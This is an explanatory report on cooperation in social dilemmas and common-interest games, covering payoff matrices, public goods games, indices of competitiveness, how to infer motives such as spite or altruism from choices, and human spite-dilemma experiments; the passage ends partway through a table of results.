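# Cooperation in opposed-interest and common-interest games, and what each shows about AI cooperativeness

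## Games of opposed and common interest

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Researchers who study cooperation rely on two kinds in particular. In an opposed-interest game, which most authors call a social dilemma, the action that earns a player the most lowers the group's total. In a common-interest game, the action that earns a player the most also maximizes the group's total, whatever the others do.

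Contributing to a shared project can be a game of opposed interest or of common interest, depending on the return. Suppose two people hold 30 tokens each, and every token contributed returns the same amount to both of them. If that amount is 0.6 tokens, the contributor loses 0.4 on each token and the partner gains 0.6, so the pair comes out 0.2 ahead. If it is 1.2, the contributor gains 0.2 and the partner gains 1.2. Someone who cared nothing for the partner would contribute all 30 tokens when the return is 1.2 and none when it is 0.6. The same contribution can therefore have different motives, and we can infer little from it, whether a person or an AI system makes it, unless we know the return.

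### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

The simplest games have two players with two actions each, conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect". A table called a payoff matrix lists what each player receives in each of the four possible outcomes. If the game is symmetric, meaning that both players face the same options and payoffs, four payoffs describe the whole matrix. R (reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

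The names come from the prisoner's dilemma. Most accounts credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor puts two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is the cooperative move, since it helps the accomplice.

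An action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. With two actions, checking this means comparing R with T, for a partner who cooperates, and S with P, for a partner who defects. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player could gain by switching alone. If each player has a strictly dominant action, those actions together form the game's only equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and the prisoner's dilemma became famous because its equilibrium is bad for both.

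### Four games from four numbers

The order of T, R, P and S determines what kind of game the players are in. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) assigns the same four numbers, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in a different order for each game. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Game and payoff order | Row player's action | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
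|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S) | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| | Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Snowdrift (T > R > S > P) | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| | Defect | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt (R > T > P > S) | Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| | Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Harmony (R > S > T > P) | Cooperate | 5, 5 | 3, 1 |
| | Defect | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, and two players who follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3. Switching from cooperation to defection always lowers the pair's total, from 6 to 5 if the partner cooperates and from 5 to 2 if the partner defects.

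Harmony is the reverse. A player gets 5 rather than 1 by cooperating with a cooperator, which raises the total from 4 to 10, and 3 rather than 0 by cooperating with a defector, which raises the total from 0 to 4. A purely selfish player therefore cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. This makes harmony interesting to anyone who wants to know why an agent cooperates, because it is the game in which self-interest alone is reason enough. Theorists have tended to find it dull, however. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) includes it only to complete the set of games, and *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) points out that it poses no dilemma for the evolution of cooperation.

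Neither action dominates in the stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch rabbits alone, and a rabbit hunter whose partner has gone after the stag gets all the rabbits (hence T is larger than P). The best reply is to hunt whatever the partner hunts, so both matching outcomes are equilibria. A selfish player's best choice therefore depends on how much he trusts the partner to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 5q on average and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q exceeds one third. A player who hunts rabbits may be just as well disposed towards the partner as one who hunts the stag, but more pessimistic about whether the partner will cooperate.

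Snowdrift also has two equilibria, but in each of them one player cooperates and the other defects. Two drivers face a blocked road. Each would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. If the partner shovels with probability q, shovelling earns 1 + 2q on average and sitting earns 5q, so a selfish player shovels only if q is below one third. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a selfish player cooperates only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate.

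Each of the two comparisons can go either way, so these four combinations of best replies are the only ones possible. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) maps them by fixing R at 2 and P at 1 and varying T and S along the two axes, which puts one game in each quadrant.

Whether defection lowers the group's total depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the 5 in the prisoner's dilemma is replaced with a 10, the order is unchanged and defection still dominates, but a player who defects against a cooperator now raises the pair's total from 6 to 10. For defection to lower the total in every case, the average of T and S must be below R and above P. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since the average is 2.5, which is between 3 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma include the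 upper limit (allowing R to equal the average), but none include the lower one. An experimenter who wants defection always to lower the group's total needs both limits.

Snowdrift with these numbers is exactly on the boundary, because the average of T and S is 3, the same as R, a tie that Lorè and colleagues note. The pair earns 6 whether both drivers shovel or only one does, so all that is at stake between them is who shovels. If T were 4, a driver who stayed in the car while the other shovelled would lower the pair's total by 1.

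### The public goods game at two returns

Four separate matrices differ from each other in several ways at once. The shared project from the opening allows a cleaner comparison, because a single number turns it from one kind of game into the other. Economists call it a public goods game: nobody can shut a non-contributor out of the benefits. Let c be a player's own contribution, c' the partner's, and m the return on contributions, that is, what each group member receives for every token that one member puts in. With 30 tokens to start from, a player's payoff is

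30 − c + m(c + c').

In *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, Gavassa Pérez (2022) uses this formula with m = 0.6 and m = 1.2, and lets players contribute 0, 10, 20 or 30 tokens. The player's own payoffs at m = 0.6 are as follows:

| Own contribution | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 10 | Partner gives 20 | Partner gives 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
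| 10 | 26 | 32 | 38 | 44 |
| 20 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| 30 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

In every column of the table, the player's payoff falls by 4 tokens for each additional 10 they contribute, so giving nothing is strictly dominant. The four corners of the table form a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 48 tokens for giving nothing when the partner gives everything (T), 36 when both give everything (R), 30 when neither gives anything (P), and 18 for giving everything when the partner gives nothing (S). The average of T and S is 33, which lies between P and R, so free riding also lowers the pair's total whatever the partner does. The pair gets 60 tokens in total when nobody contributes, 66 when one player contributes everything and the other nothing, and 72 when both contribute everything.

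At m = 1.2 the same formula gives these payoffs.

| Own contribution | Partner gives 0 | Partner gives 10 | Partner gives 20 | Partner gives 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 |
| 10 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 68 |
| 20 | 34 | 46 | 58 | 70 |
| 30 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |

In this version, every 10 tokens a player contributes raise that player's payoff by 2, whatever the partner does, so full contribution is strictly dominant. If both players contribute everything, each gets 72 (R), and if neither contributes, each gets 30 (P). If one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor gets 36 (S) and the other gets 66 (T). The pair's total is therefore 60 when neither contributes, 102 when one contributes everything and 144 when both do.

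This order, R > T > S > P, differs slightly from the earlier harmony matrix, where S was larger than T. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* counts both orders as harmony, and they are equivalent for a player who looks only at its own payoff. They differ in who earns more when only one player cooperates. In the harmony matrix the cooperator earns 3 and the defector 1, whereas in the public goods game the contributor earns 36 and the free rider 66. That gap of 30 tokens is the same as the gap between 18 and 48 at m = 0.6, because both players receive the same return from the project and differ only in what they kept. A player who minds earning less than its partner therefore has a reason to withhold tokens even when doing so lowers its own payoff. At m = 1.2, withholding all 30 tokens reduces the player's payoff by 6 and the partner's by 36.

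With n players, the game is a social dilemma when m lies between 1/n and 1, and a common-interest game when m is above 1. For two players the lower limit is 0.5. Below that, the pair together gets back less than the contributor put in, and the corner payoffs take the order T > P > R > S. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists that order under the name deadlock, a game in which defection is dominant and both players do better if both defect than if both "cooperate".

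A player privately gains or loses m − 1 on each token contributed, whatever the partner does, so no value of m produces a stag hunt or a snowdrift game. The main attraction of the design is that a selfish player never has to guess what the partner will do. Raising m from 0.6 to 1.2 changes the selfish choice from contributing nothing to contributing everything, and trust doesn't affect that choice in either game. The two games are not equally strong tests of self-interest, though, because full contribution loses a player 12 tokens at m = 0.6 and gains 6 at m = 1.2. The incentive to contribute in the common-interest game is therefore half as large as the incentive not to in the dilemma.

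Papers define "m" differently. Many sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use it for the factor by which the whole pot grows before the players divide it equally. By that definition, the two games here have multipliers of 1.2 and 2.4, and the game with the 1.2 multiplier is the dilemma.

### What "opposed" and "common" refer to

"Opposed interests" can mean that the players' interests conflict with each other. The pure case is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, so the players can't gain jointly by cooperating. The phrase can also mean that each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Gavassa Pérez uses it this way when he describes individual and social interests as opposed in the social dilemma and aligned in the common-interest game. Experimental economists who compare the two games use this second meaning, and "opposed-interest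 game" has that meaning from here on. Players in such a game can still gain jointly by cooperating, as in a prisoner's dilemma where both prefer the 3 each they get from mutual cooperation to the 1 each they get from mutual defection.

These games fit into a wider framework that the economist Thomas Schelling set out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) objected that game theorists had divided games into zero-sum games and everything else, which left the opposite extreme without a name. He proposed a range from pure conflict, such as pursuit and evasion, to pure coordination, or pure common interest, in which the players rank all the outcomes identically and win or lose together, as when two people are trying to find each other. He called everything in between mixed-motive games. He noted that "mixed" describes the players' relationship, which is part partnership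 and part competition, and does not mean that anyone's preferences are confused.

He illustrated the range with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win by getting off at the same station and neither cares which, the game is pure coordination. If both win by meeting but each prefers a different station, their motives are mixed.

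Schelling also gave a geometrical test, which plots each outcome as a point with one player's payoff on each axis. In a pure-conflict game all the points lie on a line that slopes down, and in a pure common-interest game they lie on a line that slopes up. A mixed game has at least one pair of points that slopes down and at least one pair that slopes up. In the public goods game at m = 1.2, the outcomes (36, 66) and (66, 36) slope down, so the economists' common-interest game is a mixed-motive game by Schelling's test. The harmony matrix is also mixed-motive, because of (3, 1) and (1, 3). The players agree about what each of them should do, but they don't rank every outcome alike, because each would rather be the one who gets more when only one of them contributes.

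Two people looking for each other have identical interests, but neither has a dominant action, so they are playing a coordination game rather than a common-interest game in the sense used here. A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player's best action depends on what they expect the other to do. Such games can be hard even when the players have perfect goodwill. Schelling reports that people asked to name any positive number tend to pick ones like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, while people trying to name the same number as everyone else mostly pick 1. To settle on 1, players need a sense of what will stand out to others as well as any generosity they have.

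AI researchers mostly follow Schelling's usage. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts work on pure common interest with work on mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes games of pure common interest as those in which all agents share one goal and only coordination is difficult. A paper from this literature that reports good results under "common interest" may therefore be about how well agents match their actions to a partner's, a skill that the public goods game at m = 1.2 does not require.

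*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives an example of a mixed-motive game that is not a social dilemma. Footballers on the same team all want to win. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal he scores, the game has mixed motives, but scoring still generally helps the team. The review reserves "social dilemma" for mixed-motive games in which individual incentives conflict with the group's objective, and this report does the same.

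The stag hunt, which causes the most confusion, counts here as a coordination game. Some writers call it a common interest game because both hunters like the same outcome best, but hunting the stag is the selfish choice only if a hunter expects the other to hunt it too. If the other hunts rabbits, the selfish choice is to hunt rabbits as well, which lowers the pair's total payoff from 3 to 2. Snowdrift also counts as a coordination game, even though its players need to choose different actions.

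The name a published paper gives a game can be wrong, so it is no substitute for reading the payoffs. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of language-model agents, presents the same four games as a complete taxonomy of two-player social dilemmas, including harmony, which is not a dilemma. Its numbers for snowdrift are those of its own prisoner's dilemma with the two actions swapped. One action dominates, and both players would be better off if neither took it. This is true whether the numbers are read as payoffs or, as the paper labels them, penalties.

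## What a choice can reveal about motive

If we know a game's payoffs, we can infer which motives would explain a player's choice. The simplest method is to assume that the player maximizes its own payoff plus *a* times the partner's, where *a* is the weight it puts on the partner's payoff. For a selfish player, *a* is zero. If *a* is 1, the player values a token for the partner as much as a token for itself. A spiteful player has a negative *a*, so it would give up some of its own payoff to reduce the partner's.

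### How much goodwill a contribution takes

In the two-person public goods game, each token a player contributes changes its own payoff by m − 1 and the partner's by m. The token is therefore worth m − 1 + am to the player, who contributes if that sum is positive, which means if

a > (1 − m)/m.

At m = 0.6 the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. At m = 1.2 it is −0.2/1.2, or −1/6. At m = 1 the contributor gets back exactly what it put in, so the threshold is 0, and a player will contribute if it has any goodwill and withhold if it has any ill will.

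Someone who contributes at m = 1.2 may be generous, selfish or even mildly spiteful. The choice rules out only an a below −1/6, and a player that spiteful would give up one token to make the partner lose six. Someone who contributes nothing at m = 0.6 may still have a good deal of goodwill. A player with an a of 1/2 would give up one token to get the partner three, but contributing at m = 0.6 gets the partner only one and a half tokens for each token the player loses, so the player contributes nothing.

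Observing the same player in both games narrows the range of possible values for a. A player who contributes in both has an a above 2/3, one who contributes only at m = 1.2 has an a between −1/6 and 2/3, and one who contributes in neither has an a below −1/6. No value of a would lead a player to contribute only at m = 0.6, so that pattern suggests a mistake or a motive the formula leaves out. Testing other values of m narrows the range further. For example, the threshold at m = 0.8 is 1/4, so a player who contributes there but not at m = 0.6 has an a between 1/4 and 2/3.

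Raising m above 1 makes spite harder to detect, because the threshold falls to −1/3 at m = 1.5 and −1/2 at m = 2. Keeping m close to 1 lets an experimenter detect milder spite, but a careless player then loses very little by choosing wrongly.

The same contribution is weaker evidence of goodwill in a larger group, because each token benefits more people. With n players, a token benefits n − 1 others, and a player who gives each of them weight a contributes if a exceeds (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)). At m = 0.6, this threshold is 2/3 for a pair and 2/9 for a group of four.

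In most two-action games the threshold also depends on what the partner does. If R is larger than S and T is larger than P, a player cooperates with a cooperator when a exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector when a exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, while with a defector the changes are 1 and 4. A player with an a of 1/2 should therefore cooperate only if it expects the partner to defect. In the public goods game the two thresholds are the same.

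### Wanting to finish ahead

Some players care about beating the partner. A pure rival maximizes its own payoff minus the partner's (a = −1). In the public goods game, a player gets ahead only by keeping more tokens than the partner, so a pure rival contributes nothing at any value of m, even when contributing would increase its own payoff.

In the harmony matrix from the previous section, where R, S, T and P are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rival cooperates. If it defects against a cooperator, it finishes 2 behind, whereas cooperating would have left them level. If it cooperates with a defector, it finishes 2 ahead. The thresholds are −2 against a cooperator and −3 against a defector, so only a player who cares at least twice as much about hurting the partner as about its own payoff would defect.

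A common-interest game can reveal rivalry only if T is larger than S, so that a player who cooperates alone earns less than the other player. Swapping the 3 and the 1 in the harmony matrix changes the order to R > T > S > P and raises the thresholds to −1/2 and −1/3, so the rival defects. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari gave language models the version with S above T, in which a rival and a saint make the same choice.

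Gavassa Pérez models a milder form of spite, in which a player enjoys being ahead but doesn't mind being behind. At m = 1.2, this player contributes everything if the partner contributes nothing, because it can't get ahead. If the partner contributes all 30 tokens, the player withholds everything, as long as it values each token of lead at more than 0.2 tokens of payoff. A pure rival would withhold everything in both cases.

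### The shared part and the conflict part

Any two-player game is the sum of a game in which the players have identical payoffs and a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The shared part of each outcome is the average of the two payoffs, and the conflict part is half the difference between them. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. If the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, they make $600 and $80. The shared part of that outcome is $340 for each vendor, and the conflict part is $260 for the first and −$260 for the second.

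When each vendor follows their own interest, both go to the beach and make $400 between them, though they could make $680 by splitting up. Kalai and Kalai use the decomposition to find a settlement for vendors who can sign binding agreements and pay each other. They add the best outcome of the shared game, $340 each, to the value of the conflict game when both play it well, which is $100 for the first vendor and −$100 for the second. The first vendor should therefore get $440 and the second $240, so the first takes the beach and pays the second $160. As they acknowledge, the solution applies only to players who can make such agreements and are neutral about risk.

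The decomposition is useful for studying motives even when no such deal is possible. Here it is for the public goods game when each player contributes either everything or nothing:

| Own contribution, partner's contribution | Shared part at m = 0.6 | Shared part at m = 1.2 | Conflict part at either m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 36 | 72 | 0 |
| 30, 0 | 33 | 51 | −15 |
| 0, 30 | 33 | 51 | +15 |
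| 0, 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Contributing 30 tokens always lowers the player's conflict part by 15. It raises the shared part by 3 at m = 0.6 and by 21 at m = 1.2. A selfish player adds the two parts, which gives the loss of 12 and the gain of 6 from the previous section. The dilemma and the common-interest game thus contain the same conflict and differ only in how much the players can gain together.

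A player's own payoff is the shared part plus the conflict part, and the partner's is the shared part minus the conflict part. Someone who maximizes its own payoff plus a times the partner's is therefore maximizing

(1 + a) × shared part + (1 − a) × conflict part.

The conflict part drops out when a is 1. The shared part drops out when a is −1, which is why changing m makes no difference to a pure rival. In the harmony matrix with S above T, a lone cooperator has a conflict part of +1, so both parts of the game favour cooperation.

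*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) offers a finer split into four parts. One is a nonstrategic part, which affects what players receive but not which action a selfish player should choose. In the public goods game, this part includes the return a player gets on the partner's tokens, because the player can't affect that return. A theorist interested only in selfish players could ignore the nonstrategic part, but anyone studying motives needs it, because the return the partner gets on a generous player's tokens is that player's whole reason to contribute at m = 0.6.

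### Measuring conflict with one number

A single number for how far two players' interests conflict would be convenient. *Open problem how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, asks what information beyond the payoff table would place a game between constant-sum and common-payoff. If "alignment" includes the players' goodwill, the payoff table can't be enough, because goodwill is a fact about the player. A number for the payoffs alone is still possible.

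Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, build an index from the split of payoffs into shared and conflict parts. They first subtract each player's average payoff over all outcomes, so a fixed bonus to one player makes no difference. They then divide the sum of the squared conflict parts, over both players and all outcomes, by the same sum for the adjusted payoffs. The index is 0 for a game of pure common interest and 1 for a zero-sum game.

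For a public goods game with N players, Demuynck and colleagues derive an index of (N − 1)/((mN − 1)² + N − 1), where m is each player's return per unit contributed. With two players, the index is 0.96 at m = 0.6, so this dilemma is very close to zero-sum by this measure, even though both players do better if both contribute. At m = 1.2, the index is 0.34. The selfish choice changes from keeping to contributing at m = 1, where the index is 0.5 with two players but 0.25 with four, so no fixed value separates dilemmas from common-interest games.

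For a symmetric game with two actions, the index is 2(T − S)² divided by the sum of the squared differences between all six pairs of payoffs. Maggian and Spinola (2024), in *Spillover effects of cooperative behaviour when switching tasks*, used this formula to design two prisoner's dilemmas. In both, T was 30, P was 10 and S was 0, so the conflict part was 15, as it is in the public goods game. R was 20 in one game and 29 in the other, which lowered the index from 0.9 to 0.7. In the experiment, 240 people played in groups of ten, with a new random partner each round. In the first round, 55% cooperated in the more competitive game and 60% in the less competitive one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Over the first five rounds the rates were 31% and 48%, a significant difference. Over the whole first stage they were 15% and 24%, a difference just short of significance at the usual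 5% level.

These results fit the index, but the players may simply have been responding to the smaller gain from defecting, not to the balance of conflict in the game as a whole. Raising R to 29 cut the gain from defecting against a cooperator from 10 to 1. This lowered the goodwill (a) needed to cooperate with a cooperator from 1/2 to about 0.03, while the goodwill needed to cooperate with a defector stayed at 1/2.

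Maggian and Spinola also showed some participants each game as two separate tables, one for the shared part and one for the conflict part. Cooperation rose in the more competitive game but not in the other. The payoffs were the same, so no value of *a* can explain the rise. How an experimenter displays a game can evidently affect cooperation too.

The index's main weakness for studying motive is that squaring T − S discards its sign. The two harmony orderings of 5, 3, 1 and 0 both score 0.14, although a rival cooperates in one and defects in the other. Worse, swapping T and S in the prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0 turns it into a common-interest game but leaves its score at 0.85. Cooperating now earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 1 against a defector, and it always raises the pair's total.

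An index of 0 doesn't guarantee that cooperation is easy either. Demuynck and colleagues give an example in which the second player always earns 50 more than the first, so their payoffs are identical after subtracting the averages. The best outcome gives them 95 and 145, but an outcome that gives them 40 and 90 is also an equilibrium, so each player still has to anticipate the other's choice. They compare this game with two others that have the same Kalai and Kalai settlement of 95 and 145 but index values of 0.514 and 0.997. The settlement is the same in all three because it is calculated as if players can pay each other, whereas the index is meant to measure how hard cooperation is when they can't.

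How far apart two games are in payoffs can also differ from how far apart they are in incentives. In a potential game, a single function tracks what every player gains by switching actions. In the public goods game, that function is (m − 1)(c + c'). *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) contains a potential game that is also zero-sum. Kalai and Kalai's way of splitting games would find no shared part in it, and so would miss its potential structure.

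Other indices lose different information. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport's K-index is (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation as a share of the full range of payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that games with very different incentives can have the same K-index, and that cooperation rates differ among such games. For example, the familiar dilemma with T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0 and another with 5, 4, 2 and 0 both have a K-index of 0.4. Demuynck's index is also the same for both, at 0.85. But in the first game, a player needs an a of at least 2/3 to cooperate against a cooperator and at least 1/4 to cooperate against a defector, and in the second these figures are reversed.

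Gächter and colleagues prefer three separate measures: temptation, (T − R)/T; risk, (P − S)/P; and efficiency, (R − P)/R. In three experiments with 1,993 people, cooperation consistently rose with efficiency. Temptation reduced it only when participants played several games with different payoffs, and risk had no reliable effect. These results are a problem for the competitiveness index because it correlates most strongly with risk. In a set of published prisoner's dilemmas, Demuynck and colleagues find that their index has a correlation of 0.64 with risk, −0.32 with efficiency and almost none with temptation.

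Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a measure closer to the threshold for a. A game's selfishness level is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that each player would have to receive, on top of its own payoff, for a socially best outcome to become an equilibrium. In the public goods game at m = 0.6 the level is 2, because contributing a token lowers the player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the total by 0.2. A player who receives twice the total on top of its own payoff weights its own payoff by 3 and its partner's by 2, which is equivalent to a = 2/3. At m = 1.2 the level is 0. It is also 0 in the stag hunt, where both players hunting the stag is already an equilibrium, so the measure doesn't capture the trust that this outcome requires.

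### What different motives predict

So far *a* has been a fixed number, but many people's concern for a partner depends on who is ahead or on how the partner behaves. Gavassa Pérez works out how each of several such motives would lead a player to act when the player knows the partner's contribution. The table below combines his results with the thresholds above. In the table, "everything" means 30 tokens.

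| Motive | Social dilemma (m = 0.6) | Common-interest game (m = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | Nothing | Everything |
| Altruism, a above 2/3 | Everything | Everything |
| Altruism, a between 0 and 2/3 | Nothing | Everything |
| Inequality aversion | Matches the partner if the dislike of being ahead is strong, otherwise nothing | Matches the partner if the dislike of being behind is at least mild, otherwise everything |
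| Concern for whoever has less | Matches the partner if strong, otherwise nothing | Everything |
| Reciprocity | Everything if the motive is strong and the partner gives 20 or 30, otherwise nothing | Nothing if the motive is strong and the partner gives less than 30, otherwise everything |
| Rivalry, a of −1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Purely random choice | 15 on average | 15 on average |

The inequality-averse player, from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, dislikes both being ahead and being behind. In the dilemma, the player earns 0.4 for each token it gives less than its partner, but ends up one token further ahead. It therefore matches its partner if each token it is ahead bothers it by more than 0.4. In the common-interest game, it earns 0.2 for each token it gives beyond what its partner gives, but ends up one token further behind, so it matches its partner if each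 token it is behind bothers it by more than 0.2. These thresholds are equivalent to the earlier ones for a. When ahead, the player acts as if a were positive, and a dislike of 0.4 corresponds to an a of 2/3. When behind, it acts as if a were negative, and a dislike of 0.2 corresponds to an a of −1/6.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as they mind being ahead. On that assumption, an inequality-averse player who matches the partner in the dilemma must also match the partner in the common-interest game. Gavassa Pérez expected many players to match in the dilemma but give everything in the common-interest game, and he designed his experiment around this pattern. Players who care about whoever has less can behave this way, because at m = 1.2 every token given makes both players richer.

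Reciprocity means repaying kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, so the prediction depends on what counts as kind. In the model that Gavassa Pérez uses, the standard is halfway between the most and the least that the partner could have given, leaving out choices that are worse for everyone. In the dilemma the standard is 15 tokens, so a contribution of 20 is kind. In the common-interest game anything less than 30 makes both players poorer, so 30 is the only choice left and becomes the standard. A contribution of 20 is then unkind, and nothing the partner does can count as kind. A player also gives up little by punishing unkindness in this game. His formulas imply that rewarding a contribution of 30 in the dilemma takes a motive more than five times as strong as withholding everything from a partner who gave 20 in the common-interest game at m = 1.2.

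A few pairs of motives remain indistinguishable in these two games. Selfishness and mild altruism predict the same choices in both, and separating them requires a return closer to 1, such as m = 0.9, where the threshold is 1/9. At m = 1.2, a rival and an inequality-averse player both contribute nothing if the partner contributes nothing. If the partner contributes 30, the inequality-averse player also contributes 30, but the rival still contributes nothing. Gavassa Pérez therefore had each participant fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each amount the partner might contribute.

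### Why mistakes look like motives

Suppose a selfish player understands the game four times in five, and otherwise picks at random from 0, 10, 20 and 30 tokens. Its average contribution is 3 tokens in the dilemma and 27 in the common-interest game. Someone who saw only the dilemma might conclude that the player was a little kind, and someone who saw only the common-interest game might conclude that it was a little spiteful. The selfish choice is the minimum, 0, in the dilemma and the maximum, 30, in the common-interest game, so a selfish player's mistakes can only raise its average in the first and lower it in the second. A strong altruist would contribute all 30 tokens in the dilemma, so its mistakes there lower its average and make it look more selfish than it is.

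Comparing averages from the two games doesn't fully solve the problem. A group with a few altruists and a few rivals will contribute something in the dilemma and less than everything in the common-interest game, but so will a group of selfish players who make mistakes. Having the same people play both games helps, but one choice in each is not enough. If a selfish player has only two actions and gets each game wrong one time in five, it makes both selfish choices 64% of the time. It contributes in both games 16% of the time, like an altruist, and in neither 16% of the time, like a rival. Contributing only in the dilemma, the one combination that no value of a can explain, occurs only 4% of the time.

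Mistakes may also be more common in one game than in the other. If people make fewer mistakes when they stand to lose more, we should expect more mistakes at m = 1.2, where the worst mistake loses a player half as much as it does at m = 0.6. Apparent spite in the common-interest game could then exceed apparent kindness in the dilemma even if every player were selfish.

Some competence failures are systematic. A player who mistakes every public goods game for a dilemma will contribute nothing at m = 1.2 and look like a rival. One who has learned that contributing is the right thing to do will contribute in both games and look like a strong altruist. Testing a third return, m = 0.4, can expose this habit. The player then loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.4 for each token contributed, so contributing makes sense only for a player whose a is above 1.5. An altruist who values the partner as much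 as itself would keep its tokens, but the player with the habit would still contribute.

### Why a stag hunt also requires beliefs

In a stag hunt, even a player who makes no mistakes can leave us guessing about its motives. Take the version with R, T, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let q be the probability that the player assigns to its partner hunting the stag. A player with weight a hunts the stag if

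q > (1 − 2a)/(3(1 + a)),

provided that a is above −1. For a selfish player this is the threshold of one third from the previous section. With an a of 1/4 it falls to about 0.13, and with an a of −1/4 it rises to 2/3. A mildly spiteful player who is 80% sure of its partner will therefore hunt the stag, while a mildly generous one who thinks the chance is only 10% will hunt rabbits. If we ranked the two by how often they cooperated, we would put them in the wrong order.

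An experimenter can ask players what they expect their partner to do, or can remove the uncertainty by telling them what the partner has chosen. A player who knows that the partner is hunting the stag and still hunts rabbits must have an a below −0.4, if it understands the game. A player who knows that the partner is hunting rabbits and still hunts the stag must have an a above 1/2, because it gives up its only rabbit so that the partner can have three instead of one.

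## Human experiments that compare the two games

Most public goods experiments set the return on contributions below 1, so a selfish player does best by giving nothing, and any mistake looks like generosity. In *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, Saijo and Nakamura (1995) had the same students play with a return below 1 (the dilemma) and with a return above 1 (the common-interest game). ("Voluntary contribution mechanism" is another name for the public goods game.) In the dilemma, the students gave more than nothing, as people usually do. In the common-interest game, their contributions fell short of the full amount by at least as much as they exceeded zero in the dilemma. Saijo and Nakamura read this as spite, and argued that the students cared first about ranking above the others and only then about how much they earned.

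### The spite dilemma in Japan and China

Saijo and Nakamura ran their sessions at the University of Tsukuba in 1991. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated them with 56 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and compared the results with those of 56 of the Japanese students. The students played in groups of seven, and each had 10 units of money per round to keep or invest. The return, m, was 0.7 in the dilemma and 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in the common-interest game. Each group played ten rounds of one game and then ten of the other, and half the groups started with the dilemma. A printed table showed what a student would earn for every combination of their own investment and the others' total, and after each round an experimenter wrote the group's total on the blackboard. The instructions avoided words like "contribution", "public" and "group" because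 their connotations might have influenced how much people invested.

In groups this large, a little goodwill or spite is enough to change a player's best choice. The choice changes at m = 0.7 if the player puts a weight above 0.07 on each other player's payoff, and at m = 1.43 if that weight is below −0.05.

| Students and order of play | Average investment at m = 0.7 | Average investment at m = 1.43 | Shortfall from 10 at m = 1.43 |
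|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, dilemma first | 1.8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Japanese, common-interest game first | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Chinese, dilemma first | 4.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
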